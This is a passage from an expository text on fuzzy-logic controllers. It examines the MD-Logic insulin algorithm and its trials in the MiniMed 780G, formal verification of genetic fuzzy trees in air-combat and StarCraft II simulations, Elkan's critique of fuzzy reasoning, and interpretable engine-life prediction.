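Reading the rules one at a time can mislead a doctor about the dose, because several rules can fire at once. Two of the meal rules in the patent apply more than 45 minutes after a meal begins, when glucose is above normal and the program predicts that it will stay there. Rule 126 gives no bolus if glucose has not been falling rapidly, and rule 128 gives the full bolus if glucose has been stable. Stable glucose is not falling rapidly, so both rules fire equally when the trend is exactly zero. The dose is then between zero and the full bolus,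 depending on the weights that the designers gave the rules and on which other rules fire.

### What the program learns about a patient

At rest the rules can recommend at most 100% of the calculated bolus, so the formula limits the dose. But this limit depends on an accurate correction factor. If one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 100 mg/dL and the program uses 50, every correction is twice as large as it should be. MD-Logic therefore has a learning component that estimates the factor for each patient.

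The program starts from several days of home records. Suppose glucose falls from 180 to 120 mg/dL while the patient eats 60 grams of carbohydrate and takes boluses totalling 5 units. At the patent's assumed rise of 3.33 mg/dL per gram, the carbohydrate alone would have raised glucose by 200 mg/dL. Glucose fell by 60 instead, so the insulin must have lowered it by 260, and the correction factor is 260/5 = 52 mg/dL per unit. The program can also replay the home readings and add up the boluses it would have given. If the total exceeds what the patient took, it raises the factor in proportion, which makes future doses smaller.

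Later adjustments must stay between two boundaries drawn from the patient's own history. If glucose once fell to 45 mg/dL with a factor of 40, but no lower than 85 with a factor of 60, the program draws a straight line between these points and finds that a factor of 52.5 would give a minimum of 70. The factor may then not go below 52.5. An upper boundary keeps the program from becoming needlessly cautious. Limiting adjustments in this way would have protected the drone's speed rules. The weakness of this method is that it relies heavily on a single lowest reading, and exercise or a faulty sensor can produce a low reading as easily as a wrong factor can.

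The patent's evidence for the learning part comes from ten simulated adults. Their blood glucose was between 80 and 120 mg/dL for 41% of the first automatic day and 53% of the best day. Comparing the first day with the best one makes the method look better than it is, and simulated patients don't fall ill or forget meals.

MD-Logic also has alerts, including a low-glucose alarm for cases in which stopping the insulin will not be enough and the patient has to eat something (Ziegler, Liberman and colleagues, 2015, *Reduced Worries of Hypoglycaemia, High Satisfaction, and Increased Perceived Ease of Use*). The patent allows for a second pump with glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, so that the program could correct its own overdoses.

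### From MD-Logic to the MiniMed 780G

DreaMed Diabetes, a company founded in 2014, licensed the algorithm to Medtronic, which makes the MiniMed pumps. The licence was exclusive and worldwide, according to Start Up's *Medtronic Continues To Deal In Diabetes*. Medtronic also invested $2 million in DreaMed and agreed to pay royalties, according to Dagens Diabetes' *Medtronic acquires license to DreaMed Diabetes’ artificial pancreas technology*.

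Medtronic kept its own controller rather than replacing it with the fuzzy rules. Its earlier pump, the MiniMed 670G, used proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a standard engineering method that sets the dose from three quantities: how far glucose is from the target, how much deviation has built up over time, and how fast glucose is changing. Passanisi, Lombardo and colleagues (2023) write in *Safety, Metabolic and Psychological Outcomes of Medtronic MiniMed 780G™* that Medtronic created the 780G by adding "some features" of MD-Logic to this controller.

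One of those features is a module that detects meals. PID control reacts only after glucose has left the target, and glucose can rise faster after a meal than insulin can act. When DreaMed's module detects a meal, the pump may give a larger automatic correction (Carlson, Sherr and colleagues, 2022, *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*). Patients still have to enter the carbohydrate in each meal, so doctors call the system a hybrid closed loop.

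Several settings and checks limit how much insulin the 780G delivers. The patient or doctor selects a glucose target of 100, 110 or 120 mg/dL, and can raise it temporarily to 150, for example during exercise. Another setting, the active insulin time, determines how long the program counts earlier doses. The pump can give more insulin when this is set to two hours than when it is set to four. When the program cannot rely on the sensor, it switches to Safe Basal mode. If the patient does not calibrate or replace the sensor in time, automatic control ends and the patient takes over. In the trial that Carlson and colleagues describe, patients left automatic mode 1.2 times a week on average, and Safe Basal timeouts were among the most common reasons.

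### What the trials measured

The first test of MD-Logic involved seven adults in a clinic, for 14 sessions of 8 or 24 hours. A diabetes specialist had to approve each dose, and Atlas and colleagues report that the specialists approved all of them. This is only weak evidence that the rules reproduce doctors' decisions, because the specialists didn't choose a dose themselves before seeing the recommendation. Asking them to do so would have been a harder test.

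Only two people took part in the 24-hour sessions. They were in range 73% of the time, compared with 70.5% at home. They had no readings below 70, compared with 15.3% at home, but 27% of their readings were above 180, compared with 14.2% at home. Accepting more highs to avoid lows is sensible for one day, but less so over decades. The highs occurred partly because the program received no information about meals and detected them 23 minutes late on average.

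In two of the shorter sessions, glucose fell to between 62 and 65 mg/dL for about ten minutes. According to the patent, these patients had suffered a severe low at home on an earlier night. The specialist judged that this made another more likely and stopped the experiment, even though the system's suggestions had been reasonable. The fuzzy rules had no input for a recent severe low.

Larger trials followed, mostly at night. HCPLive's *Artificial Pancreas Provides Tighter Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes* describes a crossover trial at diabetes camps in Israel, Slovenia and Germany, in which patients aged 10 to 18 used both MD-Logic and their usual treatment. They had better overnight glucose control with MD-Logic, and fewer and shorter lows. In a randomised crossover trial at home, 75 patients spent four nights with MD-Logic and four with a pump and sensor, choosing their own doses. An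 interim analysis again found fewer lows with MD-Logic. Ziegler and colleagues gave questionnaires to 59 of the patients, whose average worry about lows fell from 1.04 to 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 4. The change is small, but the patients were not very worried to begin with, partly because the trial excluded anyone with a recent severe low.

In the randomised crossover trial FLAIR (Fuzzy Logic Automated Insulin Regulation), 113 people aged 14 to 29 used Medtronic's new algorithm and the older 670G for 12 weeks each. Despite the trial's name, *New closed-loop insulin systems* (Boughton and Hovorka, 2021) lists the algorithm of both pumps as PID with insulin feedback. Time in range rose from 57% at the start to 63% with the 670G and 67% with the new system, which gave almost an hour more in range per day than the 670G. Time below range was 2.1% with both. One participant had a severe low while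 using the new system.

It is hard to know how much of the four-point gain came from fuzzy logic. Participants kept the new system in automatic mode 86% of the time, compared with 75% for the 670G, which interrupted them more often. If people outside automatic mode did as well as at the start of the trial, when they were in range 57% of the time, the 670G's automatic mode must have kept them in range about 65% of the time to reach 63% overall. Using that mode 86% of the time would have raised the overall figure to almost 64%. By this rough estimate, fewer interruptions would account for about one of the four points. The other three could come from the automatic corrections, changes to the PID controller, a lower target or the MD-Logic features.

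Passanisi and colleagues report that a further analysis of FLAIR found no difference between the two systems in glucose control after meals, when the meal-detection module should help most. However, participants were supposed to announce their meals, so there may have been few unannounced meals for the module to detect. A fair test would measure glucose control after meals that people forgot to enter.

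The pivotal trial, the main study of the new algorithm's safety, had no control group. Carlson and colleagues, several of whom worked for Medtronic, followed 157 people aged 14 to 75 for about two weeks with automatic corrections off, then for about 90 days with them on. Time in range rose from 68.8% to 74.5%, and time below range fell from 3.3% to 2.3%. Both improved, unlike in the first MD-Logic test. Time in range rose by about 10 percentage points for adolescents and 4 for adults, and it rose more at night than during the day.

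The study had no control group, so some of this improvement may be due to the extra training and attention that participants received. However, the gain was probably smaller than it would be for newcomers, because 82 of the 157 participants had already been using an automated system. Patients still initiated most of the bolus insulin themselves. Automatic corrections made up 22% of it overall, but 66% at night.

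Nobody had a severe low during the 14,134 days of automatic corrections. That is about 39 years of use, so the true rate could still be as high as one severe low per person every 13 years (the upper 95% confidence limit). The trial also excluded the people most at risk, those who had recently had a severe low or could not feel their glucose falling.

### Similar gains without fuzzy rules

Pumps without fuzzy rules have done about as well in randomised trials. Two of the systems that Boughton and Hovorka review, Control-IQ and the Cambridge algorithm, predict future glucose and choose the dose accordingly. The trials in the table compared each with a pump and sensor that did not adjust insulin automatically.

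| System | Participants | Time in range, automated | Time in range, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ | 168 people aged 14 and over | 71% | 59% |
| Control-IQ | 101 children aged 6 to 13 | 67% | 55% |
| Cambridge algorithm | 86 children and adults | 65% | 54% |

Medtronic's new algorithm gained a similar amount, 12 to 14 percentage points depending on age, over a pump that could only suspend insulin when it predicted a low, in a four-week crossover trial with 59 people. Edris and colleagues found the same pattern in children when they reviewed ten randomised trials of five algorithms. Time in range rose by 8.7 to 12.4 percentage points in the trials that used it as their main measure. The simplest explanation is that most of the benefit comes from adjusting insulin every few minutes, whatever the method.

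The 780G may still be somewhat better than its rivals. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cite a network meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials. This method can compare treatments that were not tested directly against each other. The 780G had the highest time in range, ahead of Control-IQ, and the systems had similar rates of severe lows. But the analysis ranks whole devices, each with its own sensor, pump, target and algorithm.

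To isolate the effect of the rules, researchers would have to change the algorithm and leave the rest alone, as they have done for other methods. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe a randomised crossover trial in which model predictive control, which forecasts glucose with a mathematical model of the body, kept patients in range 74.4% of the time, compared with 63.7% for PID. In a pilot trial, a neural network did almost as well as a predictive controller (86.1% against 87.5%) with a sixth of the computation. These results apply only to the versions tested. Dermawan and Purbayanto (2022), in *An overview of advancements in closed-loop artificial pancreas system*, report the objection that a different PID controller might have done better in the first comparison. The equivalent experiment for the 780G would give the same patients the same pump with the MD-Logic features switched on and off,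 which none of the trials described here did.

### Who can read the rules

Al-Dhaleai and colleagues say that fuzzy rules are interpretable and that doctors can adjust them to a patient, but that the rules are harder to tune and extend than model-based methods. Interpretability is of little use to the person wearing the pump unless the rules are available.

The patent includes only ten of its 226 rules. Readers can check the worked example's step from 73% to 1.1 units, but not the 73% itself, because the patent doesn't identify the rules that fired or give their weights. Another example refers to rule 204, but the resting set has only 96 rules and the meal set, which is numbered separately, has 130, so the example presumably comes from a different version. The patent also presents its rules and ranges as examples that others may modify, not as a description of a finished product. This helps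 to protect the invention against imitators, but it means a patient can't learn from the patent what a pump contains.

The published accounts of the 780G are less detailed. Carlson and colleagues cover the meal module in one sentence, and Passanisi and colleagues do not list the "some features" that Medtronic took from MD-Logic, so a doctor cannot tell from them whether any of the original rules are in the pump. A patient who thinks a correction was too large can see the dose and the sensor readings, but would need the algorithm and its current settings to find out why the pump gave it. Medtronic's engineers could trace the decision. If the pump used a neural network with unpublished weights, the patient would be in the same position, and the engineers could still trace the decision but would find it harder to explain.

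A company has understandable reasons to keep its rules secret, since it paid for the licence and competitors could copy them. Trials can show that a pump is safe for the people who took part, even if its code is unpublished. But tr results are averages, and an outside expert cannot use them to work out what the pump would do in a situation that no trial included, such as an unusual illness. The expert would need the rules or a proof about them. The simple proof that MD-Logic gives no bolus at or below the target relies on the patent's formula, so it applies to the 780G only if Medtronic kept that formula.

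Some patients have instead chosen automated systems whose code is public. Boughton and Hovorka describe online communities that publish the code for their own systems, such as OpenAPS and AndroidAPS, so that anyone can inspect and build them. By 2021, several thousand people were using these systems, which regulators had not approved. The evidence for them at that time came from observational before-and-after studies, and a randomised trial had only just begun.

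## Evolved fuzzy rules checked by automated proof

The proof that MD-Logic gives no bolus at or below the target relies on a line of arithmetic applied after the fuzzy rules. Proving properties of the rules themselves is harder, particularly when a genetic algorithm has chosen them. Engineers from the University of Cincinnati, the start-up Psibernetix and the aerospace company Thales have tried this with software that either proves a property or finds an input that violates it. They tested it on simulated aircraft and a computer game.

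### Many small systems instead of one

A genetic fuzzy tree consists of several small fuzzy inference systems that pass outputs to one another. A genetic algorithm sets their rules and membership functions. *Genetic Fuzzy Trees and their Application Towards Autonomous Training and Control* (Ernest, Cohen and Kivelevitch, 2015) introduced the method to control four simulated combat drones. The drones fly a fixed route and use slowly recharging lasers and a limited stock of missiles to defend themselves against incoming missiles.

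As with the 13 engine sensors, one large fuzzy system would need far too many rules. With four fuzzy sets per input, a single system with four inputs needs 4⁴ = 256 rules, while two systems with two of the inputs each need only 16 + 16 = 32. (Ernest and colleagues also count the possible conclusions, which gives 1,280 and 96.) In the drones' tree, one system chooses between laser and missile. Another system decides how long to wait before firing, but only if the first chooses the laser.

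To achieve this saving, the designers gave the system that sets the delay no input for the state of the individual drone's laser, which they judged would matter little at that point. If they were wrong, training could not correct the omission. Ernest and colleagues accept that a perfectly trained single system would always do at least as well as a tree. However, to train one, the genetic algorithm would have had to search over strings of 6.58 × 10¹⁴ digits, compared with 448 digits for the tree.

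Most of the 448 digits stand for rules. Two inputs with three fuzzy sets each give nine rules, and the string 012123133 lists their conclusions in order. The first digit means that if both inputs are in their first set, the output is in set 0. Another 37 digits adjust the membership functions. A 5 leaves an endpoint where the designer put it, lower digits shift it one way and higher digits shift it the other. Neighbouring sets stay joined, so every input value belongs to at least one set. Because each digit runs from 0 to 9, the search can move a set only a limited distance. Crossover exchanges matching sections of two strings, so the digits for one small system never end up in another.

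Because the drones' weapons missed at random one time in ten, a mediocre controller could score well by luck. The best total in training was 2,358 points, but when the researchers ran 44 of the top candidates another 40 times each, the best average was 2,073. The winner then succeeded in 91% to 100% of its attempts at 12 new missions. The researchers had given the drones enough missiles in each mission for a success rate of about 90%, so these results show that the training carried over to unfamiliar missions, but not that the missions were hard.

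### ALPHA's contests with a retired pilot

The method became widely known through ALPHA, a program that flies fighter aircraft in an air-combat simulator. Ernest and Cohen (2016), in *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control*, describe a tree with more than 150 inputs and separate branches for matters such as tactics, firing and evasion. One branch calculates how defensive each aircraft should be towards each threat, on a scale from 0 to 100%. It combines distance and altitude into an effective range, then combines that range with the threat's direction and turning rate. During training, this figure was subtracted from the score throughout a mission, so the search favoured versions of ALPHA that won without getting into danger.

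In the published contests, ALPHA had four aircraft against two, but each of its aircraft carried only four medium-range missiles. Each opponent carried four long-range and four short-range missiles, and only the opponents had a radar plane. Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel and former instructor in adversary tactics, controlled the opposing side. He easily beat the program that the Air Force's researchers had used before, but he never scored a kill against the mature version of ALPHA, which shot him down every time.

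The evolved rules could therefore beat an expert in that set-up, but the contests establish little else. Ernest and Cohen call the results preliminary and do not say how many engagements there were. ALPHA had twice as many aircraft, and Lee had helped develop its tactics and co-wrote the paper. The headline of DSIAC's *Genetic Fuzzy Tree AI Beats Tactical Experts in Combat Simulations* (2016) refers to several experts, but Lee was the only one. In Research Outreach's *Improving the safety of unmanned aerial systems* (2022), the developers claimed wins against 12 pilots, but the article doesn't describe those contests. Ernest and Cohen also explain that a solver could check ALPHA's rules for all starting conditions at once, although the results they present come from simulated combat.

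### Training a squad in StarCraft II

In *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game*, Ernest, Arnett and Phillips (2023) later carried out such checks on a much smaller tree. They trained it to fight one battle in StarCraft II, a game in which players command armies in real time. The tree controls six marines, a siege tank and a medivac, which is a flying ambulance. They face 16 zerglings, fast alien insects that attack at close range. The tank's shells also damage anything near the target, including marines. When the game's own programs control both sides, the zerglings wipe out the marines and the tank, with seven or more zerglings left on average.

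The tree has six small systems.

| System | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Marine movement | Marine's health, rate of incoming damage | Direction relative to the threat |
| Marine firing | Target's health, marines already assigned to it | Bid for that target |
| Healing | Marine's health, rate of incoming damage | Bid for that marine |
| Shot effectiveness | Target's health, damage to enemies around it | Effectiveness |
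| Shot safety | Damage to friendly units, lowest health among them | Safety |
| Tank firing | Effectiveness, safety | Bid for that target |

Each marine shoots at the target with the highest bid, and the medivac heals the marine with the highest bid. The tank also picks the target with the highest bid but fires only if that bid exceeds 50%. The tank's three systems form the only cascade in the tree.

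The researchers count 25 rules for each system and 150 in total. A single system with all ten inputs and four outputs would need 4 × 5¹⁰ = 39,062,500 rules, too many for their computer's 32 gigabytes of memory. They cut it to four fuzzy sets per input, which still left 4,194,304 rules, and trained it the same way. It improved during training but remained far worse than the tree. They also tried replacing only the tank's three systems (75 rules) with one four-input system (625 rules). This version trailed the original tree for most of the run but finished slightly ahead. Each design was run only once, so the difference could be chance, but it fits the expectation that splitting a system somewhat reduces performance.

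The fitness function was

score = 25 × marines alive + friendly health left − enemy health left − time steps/100.

The best candidate ended with four marines alive, 292 points of friendly health and no zerglings after 251 time steps, which gives 100 + 292 − 0 − 2.51 = 389.49. Like the weighted sum in job assignment, this score lets gains offset losses. If the tank kills a marine who has 10 points of health left, the score drops by 35, but it still rises overall if the same shot takes more than 35 points from the zerglings. The penalty for losing a marine is the same whether the tank or a zergling kills it.

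A population of 60 candidate trees evolved over 50 generations. Each tree fought the battle three times per generation, for a total of 9,000 battles. The game has random elements, so the researchers gave each tree the worst of its three scores. This favours reliable trees, but three battles can easily miss rare failures. A tree that loses one battle in ten has a 73% chance of winning three in a row.

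### Turning fuzzy rules into algebra

A system with low training error can still make poor decisions in other situations. Tran, Jain and Abraham, in *Adaptation of Mamdani Fuzzy Inference System Using Neuro*, used a genetic algorithm to tune the membership functions of a program that advises air-combat commanders. The program's average training error was only 0.06, but it scored a nearly hopeless situation at 0.416 and a nearly ideal one at 0.503. In a test case where the right answer was 0.939, it gave 0.498.

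A solver such as Z3, which Microsoft developed, looks for numbers that make every formula in a given set true. To prove a property, engineers give it formulas stating that some input breaks the property. Any such input it finds is a counterexample, but if it establishes that none exists, the property holds for every input, not just for chosen test cases. JKind is a model checker, a program that uses a solver such as Z3 to check systems that pass through a series of states.

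Fuzzy rules must be written as formulas before a solver can check them. Cook, Arnett and Cohen (2017) show how to do this in *A Fuzzy Logic Approach for Separation Assurance and Collision Avoidance*, for drones that must avoid one another. One of their fuzzy systems sets the turn rate when a drone has to pass in front of another aircraft. Its inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1, are the other aircraft's relative heading h (0.5 means head-on), the distance d and the closing speed c. A positive output is a left turn and a negative output is a right turn.

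Triangular membership functions consist of straight lines, so the range of h divides into stretches where each degree of membership is a simple formula. When h is below 0.5, only two of the three rules are active. Their firing strengths are (1 − 2h)(1 − d)c and 2h(1 − d)c. Cook and colleagues combine the two conclusions into a polynomial, which simplifies to

turn rate = [1 + c(1 − d)(1 − 4h)]/2.

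In this stretch the drone should turn left, so the turn rate has to be positive. The researchers used Z3 to search for values that make it zero or negative, and found that none exist. This case is simple enough to confirm by hand. The product c(1 − d) lies between 0 and 1, and 1 − 4h is greater than −1, so the expression in square brackets can't reach 0.

The proof covers the direction of the turn but not its size, which can shrink as the danger grows. When two aircraft approach almost head-on, with a relative heading of 175 degrees and the highest closing speed, the formula above gives a turn rate of 0.50 at 185 metres apart but only 0.18 at 60 metres, the distance that the study counts as a collision. Cook and colleagues noticed that the turns were too weak, especially in head-on encounters, and multiplied the output by 1.58. That makes every turn sharper but does not remove the decline.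 A Z3 check of whether the turn rate ever falls as the aircraft get closer could have found it.

A solver is especially good at finding cases that testers would miss. The researchers used JKind to check the ordinary if-then rules that decide which manoeuvre each drone makes. During development, JKind found a case that random simulations would almost never have produced, in which two drones flying head-on with an offset of 0.000000000000005 degrees turned into each other's path. The cause was a range of angles in the rules that left out one of its endpoints.

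The final rules and controllers passed every check, but two collisions still occurred in 25,116 hours of simulated flight. The drones were flying side by side and turned away from each other, as the proofs guaranteed. But their sensors covered only the area ahead, and the program kept no record of earlier positions. Once the other drone was out of view, the navigation controller turned each drone back towards its route. This cycle repeated until the drones were within 60 metres of each other. Each controller had its proven property, and the fault lay in how the controllers and sensors worked together. No collisions occurred in 9,277 simulated hours with a central system that separated the drones earlier.

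### Four specifications for the squad

Ernest, Arnett and Phillips wrote four specifications for the StarCraft tree, based on their knowledge of the game, and checked them with JKind. All the quantities run from 0 to 1.

| Specification | Result after training | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| If a marine's health is above 0.75 and nothing is attacking it, its healing bid is below 0.25 | Fails with a bid of 0.3 | Change one rule |
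| If a target's health is below 0.15 and another marine has already bid to attack it, the firing bid is below 0.25 | Holds | None |
| If a shot would damage friendly units, the weakest of them has health between 0.15 and 0.40, and effectiveness is below 0.75, the tank's bid is below 0.50 | Fails with a bid of 0.55 | Lower the outputs of the shot-safety system |
| If a shot would damage any friendly unit, the tank's bid is below 0.50 | Fails with a bid of 0.55 | Retune the tank's systems by hand |

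The healing rule was easy to repair. JKind's counterexample was a marine with a health of exactly 1 and no incoming damage. For those inputs, only one rule fires, which sets the bid to low when health is very high and damage is none. The researchers fixed the problem by changing "low" to "very low". They also tested both trees in a small battle with two wounded marines. The original tree healed the less injured marine first and lost the other, while the repaired tree saved both.

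However, the medivac heals whoever has the highest bid, so a limit on one bid doesn't determine who gets treated. If an uninjured marine's bid were 0.2 and a badly wounded marine's bid were 0.1, the specification would hold and the medivac would still heal the uninjured one. A specification that compared the two bids would come closer to what the researchers wanted, and a solver could check that too.

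The second specification, which keeps marines from wasting shots on a nearly dead target, held without repair. The paper's example of how the tree's decisions can be explained seems to contradict this. In the example, a target has a health of 0.04 and a value of 0.01 for marines already assigned, and the bid is said to be very high because "target health is Very Low and assigned attackers is None". But these inputs meet the conditions of the second specification, so the bid should be below 0.25. The example may be only an illustration, or it may come from another version of the tree.

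The wording of the specification also contributes to the problem, because it applies to any value above zero, however small. If the bid changes smoothly, a limit that holds at 0.0001 must also hold, or very nearly hold, at zero. No marine could then bid high for a dying zergling that nobody else was attacking, which was not the intent. Marines come in whole numbers, so the condition could have started at one marine.

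In the counterexample to the third specification, effectiveness and safety were both 0.5, and the weakest marine in range had a health of 0.25. This time the researchers could have changed any of the tank's three systems to bring the bid of 0.55 below 0.50. They lowered the outputs of the shot-safety system so that the rules would still make sense. In a staged battle, the tank's shells killed both marines when the original tree controlled it. After the repair, the tank held back its last shot and one marine survived.

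The tank still killed the other marine. The specification allowed that shot because the marine's health had already fallen below 0.15. It also does not protect marines with health above 0.40. A commander told that the tank's friendly fire had been "formally verified" would probably not expect either gap, and could find them only by reading the specification.

The fourth specification closes both gaps by forbidding any shot that would damage a friendly unit. The researchers tuned the tank's systems by hand until JKind proved that they met the specification. In the staged battle, zerglings crowded around a marine and the tank did not fire. The zerglings killed both marines and reached the tank, which can't hit anything close to it, and the tank's side lost. Ernest, Arnett and Phillips compare this to a speed limit, which a driver must obey even when breaking it would save time. The comparison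 is a good defence of a rule that people want obeyed whatever the consequences, but a ban on friendly fire is presumably meant to keep marines alive, and in this battle it led to the deaths of both.

It is unclear how much the repairs reduce the tree's performance in general. The researchers tried each one in a small battle designed around the fault, but they report no new score for the original battle, in which the unrepaired tree scored 389.49. Lowering all the outputs of the shot-safety system could suppress useful shots that the specifications allow. For the fourth specification, it would have been simpler to add a line of code after the tree to cancel any shot that would damage a friendly unit, just as a separate check had to stop the drone near an obstacle. The proof would then be trivial and the tank's other decisions would stay the same, although the tank would presumably still have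 held its fire in the small battle.

The search itself can also penalise violations. The patent *Optimization with behavioral evaluation and rule base coverage* (2023) describes a search that measures how well each candidate complies with formal specifications and how many of its rules the tests have used. The second measure matters because a rule that never fires in training doesn't affect the score, so the search leaves that rule's conclusion to chance. A tree trained on a single battle, like the StarCraft squad's, could easily contain such rules.

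### What lies outside the proof

The StarCraft proofs concern the numbers that enter and leave the tree. If the program wrongly calculates that no marine is within range of a shell, the tank may fire at full strength without violating any specification. Similarly, a bid below 0.50 protects the marines only if something diverts the tank's shots, because siege tanks in the game can't normally hold their fire. In the staged battles, the researchers placed a building off-screen for the tank to shoot at.

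The proofs also do not show that any marine survives, because Ernest, Arnett and Phillips did not model movement, damage or reloading. They acknowledge that this limits the proofs to properties of the tree itself. With a model of the game, a solver could establish whether the squad can ever lose a marine, but the three researchers expect this to be much more difficult. All three work for Thales, which sells the software they used. Neither the software nor the trained tree is public, so people outside the company can read the specifications but cannot repeat the proofs.

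An earlier study had less success in meeting its specifications. In *Formal Verification of a Genetic Fuzzy System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Navigation*, Arnett, Ernest and colleagues (2020) trained a tree to steer a simulated drone through a corridor and collect targets. Five sensors on the drone's front and sides measured the distance to the walls. Research Outreach lists the four specifications. The drone must not receive commands beyond its abilities when it is already at its minimum or maximum speed, and it must not start a turn without enough room ahead. If a side sensor measures less than 50 metres to a wall, the drone must turn away from that wall. In the middle of a straight corridor, it must keep flying straight.

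The drone navigated the corridor successfully in many simulated scenarios, but the tree violated several of these specifications. The article does not list which ones. The violations are arguably the more useful result for a safety engineer, because the simulations alone made the tree look better than it was. But the engineer cannot tell from a list of violations how likely the drone is to meet one in flight. A violation at a point the drone can never reach is harmless, and identifying such points again requires a model of how the drone moves.

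### Elkan's objection to long chains

A tree of fuzzy systems needs few rules because one system's output becomes another's input. Elkan (1994), in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, argued that fuzzy controllers had succeeded because they did not chain rules in this way. The typical controller of the time had fewer than 100 rules, each of which linked sensor readings directly to actions without using another rule's conclusion. Engineers could therefore change one number, observe the effect and try again. Elkan thought other kinds of rules with adjustable numbers would have worked as well, and he expected difficulties once fuzzy controllers became larger.

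Elkan supported this with a theorem about fuzzy logic. In ordinary logic, "if A then B" is equivalent to both "not (A and not B)" and "B, or neither A nor B". Suppose A is true to degree 0.2 and B to degree 0.4. The usual fuzzy operators take the smaller value for "and", the larger for "or", and 1 minus the value for "not". The first version is then true to degree 0.8 and the second to degree 0.6. Elkan proved that such conflicts disappear only if B's degree equals A's or 1 minus A's, which leaves only two truth values. He concluded that long chains of fuzzy reasoning could lead to contradictions.

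In a reply printed with Elkan's article, Hamid Berenji of NASA's Ames Research Center argued that controllers need few rules because each fuzzy set covers a wide range of values. He also pointed to controllers that worked in stages, including one for a helicopter. Serchuk, in *Elkan’s ‘Paradox’ and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, rejects the distinction between controllers and expert systems on which the objection depends, but thinks that supporters of fuzzy logic still have to show why it is the right way to model vagueness. *elkan feedback*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Edinburgh, points out that Elkan does not explain why his theorem would make long chains inconsistent.

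The theorem is a weak objection to a genetic fuzzy tree, because the program never replaces a rule with a logically equivalent one. It calculates the same formulas in the same order every time, so identical inputs give identical outputs. A solver can check those formulas without anyone having to decide what it means to be "safe" to degree 0.5.

Elkan's point about adjustment is stronger, and the StarCraft repairs illustrate it. The healing system has no chain, and changing one word in one rule fixed it. In the tank's chain, the fault could have been in any of three systems, and the researchers had to choose one. The counterexample made that choice easier than Elkan might have expected, because it included the intermediate values of effectiveness and safety.

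Berenji also observed that engineers can often collapse a two-step chain into one step. Ernest, Arnett and Phillips essentially did this when they merged the tank's three systems, and the number of rules rose from 75 to 625. Elkan's controllers had both few rules and short chains because they had few inputs, but ALPHA had more than 150 inputs and could not have had both.

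## Predicting engine life with rules whose meaning is fixed

In the StarCraft squad's tree, one small fuzzy system passes a value named "safety" to another. The genetic algorithm scored only the outcome of the battle, so nothing in training tied that value to how safe a shot was. Engine maintenance has the same problem, and people there may act on the intermediate values. For example, a tree of fuzzy systems might estimate how many flights a jet engine has left, using an intermediate value named "compressor damage". If a search can change any rule to reduce the error in that estimate, it could make this value follow a temperature that rises with every kind of fault. The estimate would improve, but the value would also rise when a turbine wears out, and a mechanic who trusted the name would open the wrong part of the engine.

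Henry and colleagues designed their 411-rule engine model to prevent this. They first fit the rules for each component to that component's condition and then freeze them, so the search for a good estimate of remaining life cannot change them. They also measured how much part of this protection reduces accuracy.

### Few rules and meaningful names

Henry and colleagues took their distinction between simple and meaningful rule bases from *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems* (Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera, 2011), which applies it to both the rules and the fuzzy sets.

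| | In the rules | In the fuzzy sets |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Number of rules and conditions | Number of sets and inputs |
| Meaning | Contradictory rules, rules firing at once | Whether the sets cover every value and differ clearly |

Most of the studies that Gacto and colleagues reviewed measured complexity, and no measure of meaning was widely accepted.

Counts are easy to compute, but they only roughly indicate how hard a rule base is to understand. *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers* (2025) gives an example in which three fuzzy rules produce the same boundaries as six ordinary ones. Readers don't always prefer short rules. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), people found longer rules more plausible on two datasets, and the researchers suspected that some had misunderstood "and". Pontoizeau, Caillière and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing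 the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases*, tested several published criteria on users and found that some mattered a good deal and others less than expected. *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index* reported a web poll that produced very different answers, and concluded that a numerical index would not be enough to win wide acceptance.

The usual measures of meaning can also miss this drift. When the search moved the drone's "near" from 10–30 metres to 2–8 metres, every distance still belonged to a set, the degrees of membership still added up to 1, and "near" and "far" were still easy to tell apart, so the new sets passed all the usual tests. Detecting the change requires comparing the new sets with the designer's original ones. Gacto and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2010. It measures how far a set has moved and how much its shape and area have changed, according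 to *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (Khaled, Kaymak and Genga, 2026).

Even that is not enough for "compressor damage", because the value has to match the physical condition that the name refers to. *Looking for a real-world-semantics-based approach to the interpretability of fuzzy systems* makes a similar point about research in the field, which had mainly studied the relation between a model and its user. Henry and colleagues could check the match because a simulator gave them the true condition of every component.

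### From 13 sensors to remaining flights

Their data come from N-CMAPSS, a public set of simulated engines that fly until they fail. They used 99 engines and 7,473 flights. For each flight, they averaged 13 sensors over the cruise phase, corrected the averages for flying conditions and smoothed them across flights.

The engines have five components on two shafts. The high-pressure compressor and turbine share one shaft, and the fan, the low-pressure compressor and the low-pressure turbine share the other. The tree follows this layout in four levels.

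| Level | Output | Rules | What sets the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Efficiency and flow capacity of each component | 270 | Fitting to the simulator's true values, then freezing |
| Component | Damage to each component, from 0 to 1 | 45 | A fixed formula |
| Shaft | Damage to each shaft, from 0 to 1 | 96, with the level below | A genetic algorithm, scored on remaining life |
| Engine | Remaining flights | Included above | The same genetic algorithm |

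Each of the ten health values has its own small system with three sensors and 27 rules. One rule for the high-pressure compressor sets the efficiency value to −0.00186 if the temperature at the compressor's outlet is high, the pressure in the bypass duct is low and the pressure after the combustor is medium. Lower values mean a worse condition. The fuzzy sets stay at fixed points in the distribution of each sensor's readings, so the meaning of "high" can't change. A reader can follow this rule, but would need data to judge whether −0.00186 is right.

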